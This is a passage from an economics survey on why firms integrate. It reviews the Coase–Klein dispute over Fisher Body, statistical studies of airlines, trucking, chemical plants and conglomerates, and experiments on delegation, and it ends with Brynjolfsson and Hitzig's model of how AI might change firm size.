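Klein, Crawford and Alchian used the same events in 1978 to illustrate hold-up, and Klein elaborated the story in later articles. In his account, the contract let Fisher Body charge its costs plus 17.6 per cent. When demand for closed cars rose sharply, Fisher Body used too much labour and built its plants far from General Motors' plants, because every extra dollar of wages or transport earned it 17.6 cents. General Motors eventually found this intolerable and bought the company. The example spread through textbooks and articles, and Crémer was still retelling it with approval in 2010.

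Coase and his research assistant, Richard Brooks, found that between 1922 and 1925 Fisher Body built new body plants in eight cities, including Flint, St. Louis and Buffalo, each close to a General Motors plant. The only two distant plants that Coase found came with companies Fisher Body had acquired, and one of the two plants was for woodworking.

Klein had relied on testimony that Alfred Sloan, a former president of General Motors, gave in an antitrust case in the 1950s. Sloan recalled that the Fisher brothers had been unwilling to invest in body plants next to the assembly plants. Coase reads this as a dispute about who should pay for the plants, not where to build them. General Motors paid for the plant at Tarrytown, and in 1922 Fred Fisher suggested building on land belonging to Chevrolet, a General Motors division, and leasing the plants to Fisher Body.

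The brothers' reluctance still fits part of the hold-up theory, since a plant beside one customer's factory is an investment specific to that customer. If the customer owns the plant, the supplier avoids the risk without a merger. Coase had learned in 1932 that customers commonly bought specialised equipment even when it stood in another company's factory. He had also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that used highly specialised machines to make car frames, mainly for General Motors. The two firms stayed separate and worked together well for decades.

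Coase has no direct evidence about production methods, but he argues that the brothers would not have wasted labour on purpose, because they held senior posts at General Motors and had other customers to keep. The share purchase strengthens his argument. If Fisher Body had wasted $100 on a General Motors order after 1919, General Motors would have paid $117.60, but 60 per cent of the extra $17.60 in profit would have belonged to it as a shareholder. The brothers and the other shareholders would have gained about $7, plus a little from the brothers' profit share. They therefore had little reason to anger their largest customer, although they would still have gained slightly from the waste.

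*Klein v. Coase III* (Truth on the Market, 2007), a blog post, describes Coase as alleging that Benjamin Klein had made up the story to fit the theory. *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (Peter Klein, 2007) reports Benjamin Klein's answer that newer evidence confirms a hold-up, which he now places in 1922. General Motors already owned most of Fisher Body's shares by then, so if he is right, a majority stake without control did not protect General Motors. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) describes the opposite view, that the 1919 contract dealt with hold-up adequately and the merger happened for secondary reasons.

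The plant locations count heavily against the original story, but there was one dispute about location. In late 1925 General Motors wanted to close Fisher Body's plant in Detroit and build a new one beside its own factory in Flint. The Fisher brothers preferred to expand in Detroit, which Coase thinks was better placed to serve their other customers. After the merger, General Motors opened the Flint plant and closed the one in Detroit. The dispute could arise without either side cheating, because they had different customers to consider, and a single owner could settle it. The episode is at least as good evidence for the theory that authority is useful for adapting to new circumstances as it is for hold-up.

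Bargaining continued even after General Motors owned all of Fisher Body's plants, because the Fisher brothers could still leave. According to *The holdup game* (2020), they threatened to leave together in 1934, and William du Pont called it "almost a hold up". Williamson had set such cases aside by assuming that the specific investment was in machinery.

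## Statistical comparisons of integrated and separate firms

Studies of many plants, routes or mergers allow economists to compare integrated firms with separate ones, which the history of Fisher Body does not. Several surveys cover this work, including one by Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade in 2007. But Mullainathan and Scharfstein complained in *Do Firm Boundaries Matter?* (2002) that researchers had mostly asked why firms integrate and had largely ignored how integration changes what they do. Selective intervention concerns these effects, which are harder to study because firms choose their own boundaries.

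### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose an airline uses small carriers to fly its short routes and can either buy each one or contract with it. Each percentage is the share of flights that run late.

| Airports | Late under a contract | Late under ownership | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 30% | 24% | Buys the carrier |
| Calm | 10% | 9% | Signs a contract |

Owning the carrier reduces delays, and the airline bought carriers at the stormy airports, where the benefit was greatest. As a result, 24 per cent of flights run late where the airline owns the carrier and 10 per cent where it doesn't, so a researcher comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that ownership causes delays. Even a researcher who correctly measured the 6-point reduction in late flights at stormy airports would be wrong to expect the same reduction at calm ones.

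Statisticians call this *selection*. It can make integration look worse than it is, but it can just as easily make it look better, for instance if well-run companies buy more suppliers. Comparisons are harder still because a firm's boundaries also depend on economies of scale and on competition in its industry, as Bresnahan and Levin note in *Vertical Integration and Market Structure*. They think economists have made some progress in testing theories of integration but less in measuring how much each cause matters.

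### Airlines that own their regional carriers

The American airline industry resembles this example. Large airlines use regional carriers for part of their networks, and own some of them. When bad weather disrupts the schedule, the airline may want to cancel or move a regional flight to protect a more important one, but an independent carrier loses money if it gives up the flight. Forbes and Lederman (2009), in *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, found that airlines were more likely to use carriers they owned between cities with bad weather and on routes closely tied to the rest of their network, where a poor decision does more damage.

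*Does vertical integration affect firm performance?* (Forbes and Lederman, 2010) compared airlines at the same airport on the same day, so they all faced the same weather. Airlines that owned their regional carrier at the airport had fewer delays and cancellations on their own flights than airlines that relied on an independent one, and the gap widened in bad weather. The result supports the theory that authority helps firms adapt to events nobody foresaw.

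A well-managed airline might buy its regional carriers and also run on time for reasons unrelated to owning them. In *What Changes with Ownership?*, Lederman and Forbes therefore proposed following the same airlines over time, since several bought regional partners in the late 1990s and some later sold them. The 2010 comparison also covers only the airlines' own flights. If an airline protects those by cancelling regional ones, part of the improvement comes from worse service for regional passengers.

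Wages are part of the reason major airlines don't buy all their regional carriers. *The Value of Relational Adaptation in Outsourcing* explains that few regional airline workers belong to unions, so contracting out saves the major airlines a good deal in labour costs. A major airline that bought a carrier would probably lose some of this saving once the carrier's pilots began comparing their pay with that of the airline's own pilots, much as Tenneco's staff might have compared theirs with the oil explorers'. But the saving comes from paying workers less, so staying separate can raise the airline's profit without making the two companies together any more productive.

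### On-board computers and who owns the truck

In American trucking, some drivers own their trucks and others drive the firm's trucks. An owner has good reason to drive at a steady, moderate speed, because that preserves the truck. An employee on a long trip may prefer to drive fast, take a longer break and still arrive on time. Until the late 1980s, the firm could hardly tell how an employee had driven, because it knew little more than when he arrived.

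Driver ownership also has a drawback. Once a truck has delivered its load, the firm wants it to carry another load home, which the dispatcher usually finds only around the time the truck arrives. By custom, a driver who owns his truck can refuse this return load. He can bargain harder than an employee because he can leave with the truck, whereas an employee who quits far from home has to find his own way back. Leaving with the truck is the owner's outside option in Grossman and Hart's model.

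Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested this trade-off with government surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. They expected drivers to own more of the trucks that made long trips, where careless driving is hardest to detect, and found this pattern in the survey data.

| Usual distance from base | Driven by owner, 1987 | Driven by owner, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
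| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

They also expected drivers to own a larger share of the trucks that rarely carry a return load, such as those that haul logs or livestock, because there is less to bargain over. In 1987 drivers owned 18 per cent of these trucks and 14 per cent of the others.

Between the two surveys, trucking firms began to install on-board computers. A simple recorder that cost about $500 logged the truck's speed, braking and fuel use. More advanced systems, at $3,000 to $4,000, also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher and let him exchange messages with the driver. By 1992 almost 35 per cent of company-driven trucks that travelled 500 miles or more from base had one of these devices, compared with about 10 per cent of driver-owned trucks. The computers let the firm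 check how an employee drove, and so measure the upkeep in the multitask model, which gave it less need to make him an owner.

Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance. One group, for example, might be Californian trucks carrying food long distances in refrigerated vans. They then checked whether the groups that adopted the most computers also moved the most towards company drivers. Following each group over time removes the effect of lasting differences between kinds of haul. Their main estimate is that raising the share of trucks with computers from zero to 20 per cent lowered the share of driver-owned trucks by 8 per cent, and by 15 per cent on long trips. By that estimate, the spread of computers would account for slightly more than a quarter of the overall decline in driver ownership between 1987 and 1992.

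Other results fit the same explanation. Trucks with computers used less fuel, and the difference was larger when the driver was an employee than when he owned the truck, because owners already had a reason to drive carefully. Computers also reduced driver ownership more where return loads were common and a driver who owned his truck therefore caused the firm more trouble.

However, the firms chose which trucks to equip with computers. If return loads became more plentiful in some part of the market, firms there might have hired more company drivers and bought more computers without one causing the other. The main estimate also relies on the 426 groups, out of 3,676, that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler calculation that included every group found a small effect that might have been zero. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to the many groups that started with no driver-owned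 trucks, where the share could not fall. When they corrected for this by another method, the estimated reduction was larger, at 13 per cent overall and 17 per cent on long trips.

Better information made integration more attractive in trucking, probably because the computer recorded the driver's behaviour, and a firm can base rules or pay on speed and braking. In Crémer's model, better information makes integration less attractive because the owner learns how able the manager is and cannot ignore it.

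Better information does not always favour larger firms. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied companies that could ship goods in their own trucks or hire a trucking firm. Between 1987 and 1997, on-board computer features that monitored drivers led companies to use their own trucks more, while features that helped allocate trucks led them to hire outsiders. A trucking firm with many customers presumably gains most from knowing where every truck is, because it has more loads to match with them. Like the telephone in Coase's argument, the on-board computer affected both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using the market.

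### Chemical plants that ignore the market

Vinyl chloride monomer is a chemical used only to make the plastic PVC. It is a standard product traded in fairly active markets, so a producer can sell it to other companies, make PVC from it, or both. Mullainathan and Scharfstein compared producers that also made PVC with producers that didn't, using yearly data on plants in 17 countries from 1974 to 1998.

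When a country's PVC makers used 10 per cent more monomer, independent monomer producers raised their capacity by nearly 10 per cent, and integrated producers by less than half a per cent. If headquarters had practised selective intervention and left its monomer plants to respond to the market, those plants should have expanded about as much as the independent ones. The comparison tracks each firm's changes over time, so it does not matter that some firms were always larger than others.

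Mullainathan and Scharfstein considered whether this was sensible, since independent producers might be building too much in good times. But a firm that timed its investments well would hold back when its competitors already had a lot of capacity, and integrated firms responded less to that too. For a given level of consumption, a 10 per cent rise in competitors' capacity went with a fall of about 1.8 per cent in an independent producer's capacity and 0.5 per cent in an integrated one's.

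Integrated producers set capacity mainly to meet the needs of their own PVC plants. When those plants needed 10 per cent more monomer, producers that made less than they needed raised capacity by almost 7 per cent. Those that made more than they needed, and so probably sold the rest, raised it by almost 5 per cent. This second group also responded a little to the outside market, though much less than independent producers did.

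Managers who think of themselves as PVC makers may not notice opportunities to sell monomer, or may lack the contacts to sell it. The firm may also price monomer internally at average cost, so the people who plan capacity do not see a rise in the market price. Mullainathan and Scharfstein suggest both explanations but cannot tell which is right. Either would add to Rothbard's argument that a firm cannot calculate without market prices, because these firms had a market price available and may not have used it.

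The evidence does not show that integration harmed these companies. Mullainathan and Scharfstein had data on capacity but not on prices or on how much each plant produced, so an integrated firm might have met higher demand by running its plants harder. Some companies may also have bought monomer plants only to secure their own supply. In that case, the plants were run as headquarters wanted, even though independent owners would have run them differently.

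### Research inside conglomerates

A conglomerate is a company that owns businesses in several unrelated industries. Its headquarters collects cash from all of them and decides which to fund, an arrangement that economists call an *internal capital market*. Armen Alchian, Williamson and Jeremy Stein argued that headquarters may direct money better than banks and shareholders can. Others, including Raghuram Rajan and David Scharfstein, thought that strong divisions in conglomerates support weak ones, a kind of corporate socialism.

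Researchers first compared the stock market value of conglomerates with that of similar separate firms. Conglomerates sold for less, but later work suggested that this discount could be explained by poor data and by selection, since companies that diversify may have been worth less before they diversified.

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, made a better comparison, between firms acquired in friendly takeovers and firms whose friendly takeovers collapsed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. He judged the reasons by reading news reports of each failed deal. If he judged them correctly, it was largely a matter of chance whether a firm in his sample was acquired or stayed independent.

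He measured how novel a firm's research was by how often later patents cited its patents, and compared the change in each group. Suppose patents in both groups averaged 10 citations before the deals, and afterward averaged 4 at the acquired firms and 9 at the others. The merger would then account for 5 of the 6 citations lost at the acquired firms, and something that affected both groups would account for the sixth.

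The novelty of research at the acquired firms fell by about 60 per cent relative to the firms that stayed independent. This happened when a conglomerate bought a firm in a different line of business, but not when related businesses merged. The fall was larger when the buyer already moved a lot of money between its divisions. In Seru's explanation, which resembles the model of lobbying, researchers know more than headquarters about whether a new idea will work, and they have reason to exaggerate if headquarters can shift their budget elsewhere. Headquarters expects this and becomes reluctant to fund novel projects.

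After the mergers, inventors left the merged and independent firms at similar rates, but the average inventor's patents at the merged firms lost more than half their impact. If the same happened at Houston Oil, the figures on departures did not reflect the harm to the work of the explorers who stayed.

The property-rights models leave out firms run by salaried managers who have little ownership to lose. Many of the acquired firms in Seru's data were probably of this kind, because the data come from Compustat, a database made up largely of publicly traded companies. Merging still changed what their researchers produced, as Williamson had expected.

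Although the mergers weakened research, Seru found no difference between the two groups in market value or accounting results. He thinks the buyers made up for the loss by moving research outside the company, because they entered more alliances and joint ventures after the merger. Buyers that did so accounted for about 40 per cent of the fall in research. Citations may also overstate the value of the novel research, or the buyers may have saved money on it. In *Firm Boundaries Matter* he also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let divisions control their own research budgets, which would make it harder for headquarters to take the money away.

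Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with withdrawn mergers and also found that acquired firms became less innovative. But they report that research productivity rose significantly elsewhere in the combined company after the merger, so the company as a whole may not have become less innovative. They also find that conglomerates get more innovation out of their research than firms in a single line of business, even though they spend less on it. Conglomerates did better when their businesses used related technology, or when senior executives coordinated the research. The comparison between conglomerates and other firms is more open to the selection problem than the comparison of mergers is. Even so, the finding on executives is hard to reconcile with the view that headquarters should stay away from research.

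### Plants that send nothing to their sister plants

If firms own their suppliers to avoid hold-up, the supplying plants should send much of their output to the firm's other plants. *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2012) tested this with confidential American census records for 1993 and 1997. The sample had about 67,500 yearly plant records and about 6.3 million shipments, all from plants whose owners also had plants, warehouses or shops in an industry that used the product.

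Nearly half of the plants reported no shipments to their owner's other establishments. At the median plant, 0.4 per cent of shipments stayed inside the firm, and less than 0.1 per cent by value. About 1 plant in 100 shipped only to its own firm, much like the desert oil well and its pipeline. These plants were unusually large, which helps explain why internal shipments made up 16 per cent of the total value.

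If anything, the method probably overstates internal trade. The census records show only the postal district each shipment went to, so Atalay and colleagues counted a shipment as internal if the firm owned a suitable establishment there, even though it might have gone to a neighbour. Even when they widened the area to a whole county, a quarter of the plants sent nothing to their own firm.

A low share could also arise because the supplying plant is much bigger than the plant it supplies. If a copper mill makes $100 million of metal a year and its owner's pipe factory needs only $10 million, the mill could meet all the factory's needs and still ship only 10 per cent of its output inside the firm. Atalay and colleagues therefore also measured internal shipments as a share of what the firm's own plants used, whenever those plants used less than the firm made. By this measure, 44 per cent of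 the firms for which they had data still reported no internal shipments. Firms that both made a product and bought it for their own use often sold all their output to others.

Atalay and colleagues suggest that firms own successive stages of production mainly to share intangible inputs such as good management, marketing skill and technical knowledge. After a plant changed owners, it began shipping to places the new owner already served and making products the new owner already made. Plants in vertically integrated firms were also more productive, but most had been more productive before they joined, which is another case of selection. Hortaçsu and Syverson found that vertically integrated cement and concrete producers were more productive too. But firms with large local concrete operations that made no cement were also more productive, so size seems to have mattered more than owning both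 stages.

If the main purpose of a firm were to share knowledge, the best-managed firms would have reason to keep buying plants, because knowledge can serve a hundred plants as well as ten. Atalay and colleagues suggest that the best managers do oversee more plants, but they do not explain what stops them from taking on still more. Their evidence weakens hold-up as a general explanation of why firms own what they own, but it does not explain the cost of integration.

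Ownership does affect where plants send their goods. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues published their main results as *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014). Their later paper, *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (2019), found that when a firm had one more plant able to use a product in some district, shipments there rose as much as if the district had been 40 per cent closer. Most of a plant's output still goes to other firms because most of its possible customers belong to them, but it favours a sister plant over an equally distant plant owned by another firm.

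### Measuring the limit to size

None of these comparisons shows how fast the cost of organising rises as a firm grows, which Coase's argument requires. Canbäck (1997), in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, looked for evidence of four limits that Williamson had predicted: workers in larger firms become more specialised and less committed, managers lose touch with the world outside, salaries weaken incentives, and messages become distorted.

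He found only about 60 works that discussed such costs in any depth, few of which tried to measure them. He concluded that the literature supports all four, and that bureaucracy slows the growth of large firms more than it lowers their profits. Companies made up of separate divisions did better than those run as a single unit. He could not tell whether economies of scale made large firms more profitable than small ones. He uses "confirmed" to mean only that the literature did not contradict a claim, and a reviewer who starts from Williamson's categories will tend to find evidence that fits them. He left the statistical test, on 784 American manufacturers, to his doctoral thesis.

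The cost data that Canbäck reviews show no obvious limit on firm size. As output rises, the cost of each unit usually falls at first, then stays about the same over a very wide range, and rises only at very high output, if at all. This explains why large and small firms can survive side by side, but it is harder to reconcile with a fixed limit on what one management can handle. If firms had one best size, a growing economy would add firms of that size, but the economist Robert Lucas observed that existing firms meet most of the growth in demand by expanding.

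Canbäck also pointed out that no American company had more than a million employees. Walmart, the largest, had 910,000 in 1998 and has since passed two million. There may still be a limit, since better technology or management could have raised it, but the size of the largest firms is weak evidence of where it lies.

Selection affects this evidence as well. If Coase was right about when firms stop growing, the firms in the data are mostly ones that stopped in time, so their costs are poor evidence of what their costs would have been at twice the size. Firms that grew too large are more informative. Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala, in *Postmerger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm*, found that within three years of a takeover, buyers had sold 27 per cent of the plants they acquired and closed another 19 per cent. They were more likely to sell plants outside the acquired firm's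 main business, and plants in industries where the buyer had no particular advantage. Some buyers may have planned the sales from the start, and closing plants can be one of the gains from merging. But buyers who could run any plant at least as well as its next owner would have had little reason to sell so many.

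## Experiments on authority, ownership and delegation

In an experiment, the researcher decides who owns an asset or holds authority, usually at random, so firms' own choices don't distort the comparison. In most of these experiments, students play short games for money in a laboratory. The researcher can also use the rules of the game to make a decision irreversible, so that nobody has to trust a promise. This helps separate two reasons why headquarters might interfere with a division. It may be unable to commit to holding back, or the people who run it may not want to hold back.

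### Ownership and the incentive to invest

Under Grossman and Hart's bargaining rule, each side receives what it could get elsewhere (its outside option) plus half of the gain from agreeing. Other theorists expect the two sides to split the total equally unless one has an outside option worth more than half, in which case that side receives exactly the value of that option. Economists call this second rule the *outside option principle*.

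These rules can lead to different investments. Suppose an investment of *i* costs the investor *i*²/2, trade between the two sides then yields 10 + 4*i*, and the investor would get a fixed amount *w* without trade. The best investment for the pair is 4. Under Grossman and Hart's rule, the investor receives *w* + (10 + 4*i* − *w*)/2 = 5 + 2*i* + *w*/2. An extra unit of investment brings him 2 whatever *w* is, so he invests 2. Under the outside option principle, he receives either 5 + 2*i* or *w*, whichever is larger. If *w* is 6, he still invests 2 and is left with 7 after the cost of investing. If *w* is 8, he does better to invest nothing and take the 8.

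*On the Relation between Asset Ownership and Specific Investments* (Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof, 2001) tested both predictions in the laboratory, using a simplified version of the theory and raising the amount that investors would receive without trade. The differences between treatments fitted the theory, but people invested more on average than it predicted. The investors' partners regarded a high investment as fair behaviour that deserved a reward, and investors counted on this.

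Unlike the plant owner's outside option in the earlier model, *w* does not depend on the investment, so a higher *w* never makes the investor put in more. If people bargain by the outside option principle, giving someone a valuable asset can even make him invest less.

The principle also suggests a way to prevent hold-up. Suppose the partner, who invests nothing, could get 14 elsewhere. He then receives 14 and the investor keeps the rest, including the full 4 from an extra unit of investment. The investor therefore invests 4, the best amount for the pair. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) describes an experiment on this case. When the partner's outside offer was good enough to affect the split, people invested less than the efficient amount. When it was not, hold-up was less harmful than the theory predicted.

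Fairness thus seems to preserve some investment that the property-rights model predicts would be lost. It should reduce the gain from integrating a supplier, and perhaps also the harm, since a manager who expects fair treatment from a new owner has less reason to hold back investment. But rewarding a fair partner costs little when the sums are small, and it is hard to know how much of this generosity would remain in a negotiation over a refinery.

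### Principals who keep control at a loss

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) studied authority rather than ownership. The 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, earned about $35 in a typical one-hour session. The game lasts ten rounds and pairs a principal with an agent for one round at a time.

The two players see 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one is best for the principal and pays her 40, one is best for the agent and pays him 40, and the rest pay nothing. Each player chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 100 and pays 25(*e*/100)² points for an *e* percent chance of learning what every card is worth. The player without authority then recommends a card, and the player with authority picks one. The principal has authority at first, but before either player chooses an effort she can delegate it to the agent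 for that round, and she cannot take it back.

Whether she should delegate depends on what she earns from the agent's best card. Say it pays her 35, while her own best card pays him 20. If she keeps authority, theory predicts an effort of 45 from her and 35 from him. She can expect 28.3 points from the cards, or about 23.3 after paying 5.1 for her effort. If she delegates, her predicted effort falls to 25 and his rises to 55. Her expected points from the cards fall to 27.1, but her effort costs only 1.6, which leaves her about 25.6. The agent's expected earnings after the cost of effort also rise, from 17.2 to 20.1.

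Fehr and colleagues ran four versions of the game. The earnings in the table are the principals' averages.

| Principal's payoff from agent's best card | Agent's payoff from principal's best card | Delegation pays in theory | Principals who delegated | Earnings with authority kept | Earnings after delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | No | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | No | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
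| 35 | 35 | Yes | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Yes | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

In the last two versions, principals who delegated earned 30 and 45 per cent more than those who did not. Selection may again explain some of this gap, because the principals chose whether to delegate and the better players may have been the ones who did. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked every principal how much effort she expected from the agent under each arrangement. By those expectations, 92 per cent of the decisions to keep authority in the last version cost the principal money, and 75 per cent would have been mistakes even if she had planned to make no effort after delegating.

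Practice helped only a little. In a separate treatment with 32 principals, 50 rounds and a larger predicted gain from delegating, principals delegated in 56.5 per cent of the last 25 rounds.

Weak commitment cannot explain this reluctance, because the computer enforced delegation for the whole round. Some of it may be inertia, since they started with authority and had to act to give it up.

### What authority does to effort

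Nearly all the agents stated in advance how hard they would work with authority and without it, so the averages for the two cases describe the same people. In the last version of the game, average effort was 65 with authority and 17 without, while the model had predicted 55 and 35. Gibbons summarizes the property-rights theory as saying that gaining control means losing initiative, and this effect was stronger in the game than the theory predicted.

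When the principal had authority in that version, agents chose no effort half the time, which is almost never sensible. Raising effort from zero to 5 cost 0.06 points and would have earned the agent about 0.6, given how hard the principals worked. But effort varied widely. Some agents worked harder than was worthwhile, and average effort was close to the best reply to what agents expected of the principal. Only a minority always chose no effort, so a firm could reduce the loss by putting other people in the subordinate jobs, if it could tell them apart.

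People with authority, by contrast, worked harder than their own expectations justified in all four versions, whether they were principals or agents, and they did not learn to stop. A headquarters staffed by such people would put too much effort into finding out what its divisions should do, and the divisions would respond by finding out less themselves.

### Being overruled

Part of the reluctance to delegate seems to come from a dislike of being overruled. A principal who has delegated gets the same 35 points from the agent's best card whether or not she knows where her own best card is. Yet principals who knew and were overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had learned nothing. After the 50-round treatment, principals rated both situations on a seven-point scale, giving 4.6 to being overruled and 6.0 to not knowing.

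Fehr and colleagues then designed a treatment in which a principal who delegated could make no effort and so could not learn anything. Principals delegated in 67 per cent of rounds, compared with 41 per cent in a similar game in which they could be overruled, even though delegating paid more in that game.

These principals most disliked seeing what they would have done differently after giving up the right to do it. Headquarters is in the same position when it promises to leave a division alone but keeps reading its reports. Crémer's well-informed owner interferes because he gains from it at that moment. The Zurich results suggest that knowledge may also make restraint unpleasant when interfering would bring no gain.

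It is less certain why people are reluctant to delegate. In a lecture, Fehr (2010) attributed the reluctance to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. By 2013, he and his co-authors preferred regret as the explanation. A principal who is overruled knows that she would have got her own card if she had kept control, and people who expect to feel that regret may avoid delegating. Their evidence includes a set of small gambles that participants could accept or refuse. Each refusal was associated with a 12 per cent lower likelihood of delegating. But as Fehr and colleagues acknowledge, people who dislike losses would refuse the same gambles, so this evidence alone cannot show which explanation is right.

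### The price of control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, set out to measure how much people would pay for control itself, apart from what it earns them. This is hard because someone who refuses to delegate may do so only because they distrust the agent or dislike risk.

A principal first states the minimum effort the agent must make for her to let him decide. At exactly that effort, she should be indifferent between keeping control and handing it over. Each option is a lottery, with some chance of success and some chance of failure. Later, the researchers show her the same two lotteries without mentioning control or agents, and ask what each is worth to her. Suppose she values the delegation lottery at 117 and the control lottery at 100. Since she was indifferent between them when the second came with control, control must have been worth 17 to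 her.

Bartling and colleagues report in the 2013 version of their paper that the delegation lotteries were worth 16.7 per cent more on average than the control lotteries. Most participants put a positive value on control, and the result held across ten versions of the game with different payoffs. The method does not depend on what the principal believes about the agent, and the researchers argue that it also accounts for her attitude to risk and her concern for the agent's payoff. However, people asked to name a minimum may ask for too much out of habit, as they would when selling a car, and the calculation would count that as a preference for control.

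In this experiment, the value of control rose with the amount at stake, so it was not a fixed preference worth only a few coins. This partly answers the usual objection that laboratory stakes are too small, though the stakes were still far smaller than those in a takeover.

Other experiments cited by Bartling and colleagues had similar results. Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens found in 2012 that principals chose to control agents even when the agents' interests matched their own perfectly. Owens, Grossman and Fackler found the same year that people relied too much on their own answers to quiz questions when they could have been paid based on a partner's answers instead.

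People may value control for reasons that have little to do with power. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira ran treatments in France and Japan to distinguish three motives: power over others, independence from others, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. Finding the preference in both countries also makes it less likely that it is peculiar to Swiss students.

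A desire for control could keep some firms from merging. Suppose an owner's business is worth 100 to any buyer, a merger would add 10, and the owner values running it himself at 17. He will refuse any price up to 110, so the merger will not happen even though it would increase output. Bartling and colleagues cite as anecdotal evidence the planned merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which collapsed in 1998 because their top executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired.

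The same taste for control gives executives a reason to buy other companies, and a buyer who has it may pay more than the owner's 17. It therefore doesn't explain well why firms stop growing. It better explains why headquarters interferes after a merger, and it gives some support to Williamson's claim that managers have an urge to manage, which he could only assert. To the extent that interference comes from this human taste, better contracts would not prevent it, but a decision-maker without the taste would not interfere for that reason.

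### More freedom for purchasing officers

Laboratory games last an hour or two and don't affect participants' careers. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 600 officers who buy supplies for public offices. It was run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, in 26 districts. Monitors normally have to approve the officers' spending. The experiment transferred some of the monitors' authority to the officers and introduced financial rewards for good performance.

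Freedom alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The monitors are there to stop officers wasting or stealing public money, but in this case their control seems to have cost more than it saved.

Freedom lowered prices most for officers whose monitors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall and worked only where the monitor did not cause such delays. This makes sense, because an officer who finds a cheap supplier in March cannot earn a bonus for it if his monitor won't let him buy until June. An officer with a prompt monitor already controls most of what affects the price, so extra freedom adds little, and a reward for using that control well can add more.

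Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that freedom and strong performance pay should go together. In Punjab, however, each helped under a different kind of monitor, so a government that could adopt only one would have to know which kind it had. This makes it hard for a headquarters to decide how much freedom to give its divisions, because the monitors who do the most harm may also be the ones who report that close supervision is necessary.

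Bandiera and colleagues avoid the objections about students and small stakes, but their officers all work for one provincial government, which has no profits and no competitors. The experiment moved authority between that government's employees without changing who owned anything, and the government could take the authority back.

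## Models of how AI changes the size of firms

AI could make large firms cheaper to run, but it could also make buying from other firms cheaper. Researchers disagree about the net effect, mostly because they look at different costs. The most complete model, by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, predicts larger firms whose local managers have less freedom.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. People on the spot have much useful knowledge, such as which lorry is travelling half empty today, that goes out of date before they can pass it on. Hayek concluded that those people should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what would change if AI could collect this knowledge and act on it.

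### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig adapt the ownership model of Grossman, Hart and Moore. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, who can work together only through headquarters. All three make investments that no contract can cover, such as a manager learning what people in his neighbourhood like to eat. They then bargain, and each receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the three could join.

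Three people can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager joins last and completes the group. In one, he joins second, just after headquarters. In the other three, he joins before headquarters, so he adds only what he can produce alone. He therefore receives a third of what his investment adds to the full group, a sixth of what it adds when he works with headquarters, and half of what it adds when he works alone.

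Let *V* be what a unit of his investment adds to the full group, and *v* what it adds when he and headquarters have only his own café. Two more numbers describe the business:

- The *coordination multiplier* λ is at least 1. If headquarters controls both cafés, the unit of investment adds λ*v* instead of *v* when the manager works with headquarters.
- The *local autonomy parameter* α lies between 0 and 1. A manager who has his café but no headquarters gets α*v* from the unit.

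| Owner of the cafés | What a unit of investment brings the manager |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | *V*/3 + λ*v*/6 |
| Each manager owns his own | *V*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2 |

If headquarters owns the cafés, a manager on his own has nothing to work with, so the last term disappears. He still has more reason to invest when headquarters owns them if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or equivalently λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, because it can bring both cafés to a deal with either manager. As in Hart and Moore's model, everyone invests too little. If λ is above 1 + 3α, headquarters and both managers all invest more when headquarters owns the cafés, so the joint surplus rises.

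Suppose *v* is 10, *V* is 10λ and α is 0.2, so the threshold is 1.6. An investment of *x* costs *x*²/2. Headquarters' investments are worth as much as a manager's, but headquarters can produce nothing without a manager.

| λ | Each manager invests (local / central ownership) | Headquarters invests (local / central) | Joint surplus (local / central) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 5 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 128 / 119 |
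| 1.5 | 7.7 / 7.5 | 8.3 / 10 | 262 / 269 |
| 1.8 | 8.7 / 9 | 9.3 / 12 | 361 / 387 |

At λ = 1.5 central ownership is better even though the condition fails, because headquarters' extra investment outweighs what the managers hold back. In this example, central ownership is better when λ is about 1.34 or higher. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a business that does not meet it may still gain from centralising.

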